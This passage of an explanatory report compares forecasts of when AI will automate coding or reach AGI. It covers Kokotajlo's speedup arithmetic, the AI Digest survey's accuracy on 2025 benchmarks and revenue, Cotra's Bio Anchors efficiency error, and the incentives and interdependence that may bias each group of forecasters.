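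Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21

That gives a date of about May 2028. The next table changes only the present speedup, using other estimates he considered.

| Present speedup | Basis | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
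|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Top of the range the authors take from METR's second trial | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.7 times | Greenblatt's estimate for all AI research labour | 24 | August 2028 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |

The growth rate also depends on estimates by Anthropic's staff, so errors in those estimates can carry over into an outside forecast. In surveys seven months apart, staff reported that their speedup had risen from 1.25 to 4 times, which means the gain doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo used a slower rate because Claude Mythos Preview was above the usual trend and because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. The first survey covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

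All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried to do so before looking at the results, but say they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views.

The forecasters also adjusted the model's output using their own judgment. Lifland chose later dates than the model's to allow for shortages of training data and unknown errors. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's forecast was too confident, and lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

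The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, a late arrival would not prove the forecasts wrong.

Kokotajlo's forecast is earlier than most outsiders' but more cautious than some of the developers' statements. His median date for the automation of coding alone is mid-2028. Jack Clark's probabilities imply a roughly even chance that AI will be able to build its own successor, a much harder task, by the second half of 2028. Anthropic's early-2027 projection is only about what is possible, so someone with a 2028 median could still accept it.

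### What larger groups of forecasters expected

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, surveyed 421 people at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 for their forecasts of how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
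|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
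| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two benchmarks but guessed too high on one and too low on two. Their revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. An out-of-date starting value explains only part of this error. Several people expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct starting value of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

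The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median was 60% for cyber security, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three categories. The average Brier score for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the forecasters found risk ratings harder to predict than benchmarks.

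Half of the survey's respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate on the survey, though the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can therefore predict next year's benchmark scores well without reliably predicting when AI will automate research. Lifland's and Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil's forecasts for the arrival of AGI differ by decades, largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a weaker measure of progress towards it.

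The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave lower forecasts, which progress soon outpaced. The median expert predicted a score of 14% on a hard coding benchmark, but a model has since scored 33%. The median expert also expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but the measured horizon had already reached 3.1 hours in May. Even if that horizon doubled only every seven months, it would pass 3.4 hours within a month.

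Forecasters on the public website Metaculus moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and into 2026. In February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). In July their median for the first general AI system was October 2032. It is too early to score these dates, and they are for general AI, which is harder to achieve than automated coding at an AI company.

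The scorecard grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, who predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four as still open or too early to grade.

### A forecast that was probably twenty years too late

The errors at the AI Futures Project made AI appear to arrive too soon. Ajeya Cotra's earlier and very influential 2020 model contained a mistake that made AI appear to arrive too late. Her forecast was based on the computation in human brains and had a median in the early 2050s.

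Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of Ajeya Cotra's reasoning has held up. She was close on how quickly companies would increase their spending and how quickly chips would get cheaper. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. She had based her estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, and said at the time that she had studied this part of the model least.

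Cotra expected the effective computing power available for training to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. When a later analyst, John Crox, put the measured growth rates into an updated version of the model, its forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. She had published her assumptions, so others could find the error in her model. *AI 2027* also published its assumptions, but nobody can check Anthropic's early-2027 date in this way.

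### What could bias each group

AI companies benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe that powerful AI is close. Anthropic also used its 2025 forecast to argue for government policies. Even so, some of the companies' forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. OpenAI underestimated what AI would do in mathematics, and Anthropic's Logan Graham slightly overestimated how long OpenAI would take to match Claude Mythos Preview.

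Developers can also see models and experiments that outsiders can't. This may have been only a small advantage in early 2026, because the public was getting the best coding models about a month after the companies had them, as the AI Futures Project accepted. The advantage grew later in the year, when Anthropic kept several strong models inside the company.

Private information seems to have helped developers most in predicting events inside their own companies. Greenblatt, for example, expected much less acceleration in 2026 than METR measured at Anthropic, whose staff had reported large gains for months. Private information hasn't yet helped much in predicting when AI will replace people. Redwood Research gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, which fits METR's autumn findings better than Anthropic's expectation does.

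People who write detailed scenarios of fast progress usually already believed it was likely. *AI 2027* also made its writers known for one particular year, which gives them a reason to grade the forecast generously. It is somewhat reassuring that they moved their dates later in 2025, when progress was slower than they expected, and earlier in 2026, when it was faster.

Members of a large panel have less at stake, but many have little contact with the newest models and may rely on how fast technology has changed in the past. They can also go wrong by guessing at companies' motives. Some people in the AI Digest survey predicted low scores on Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing evidence that their models were good at hacking, but the score rose to 82%. Recruitment can also skew a panel. AI Digest found its forecasters mainly through its newsletter and X posts, so they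 were unusually interested in AI and worried about it.

The outsiders are also less independent of one another than they appear. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis of that survey, builds its forecasts partly on METR's data, and adjusts them towards Greenblatt's opinions. Greenblatt used *AI 2027* to set his milestones for Anthropic and thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. When these forecasters agree on a date around 2030, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.
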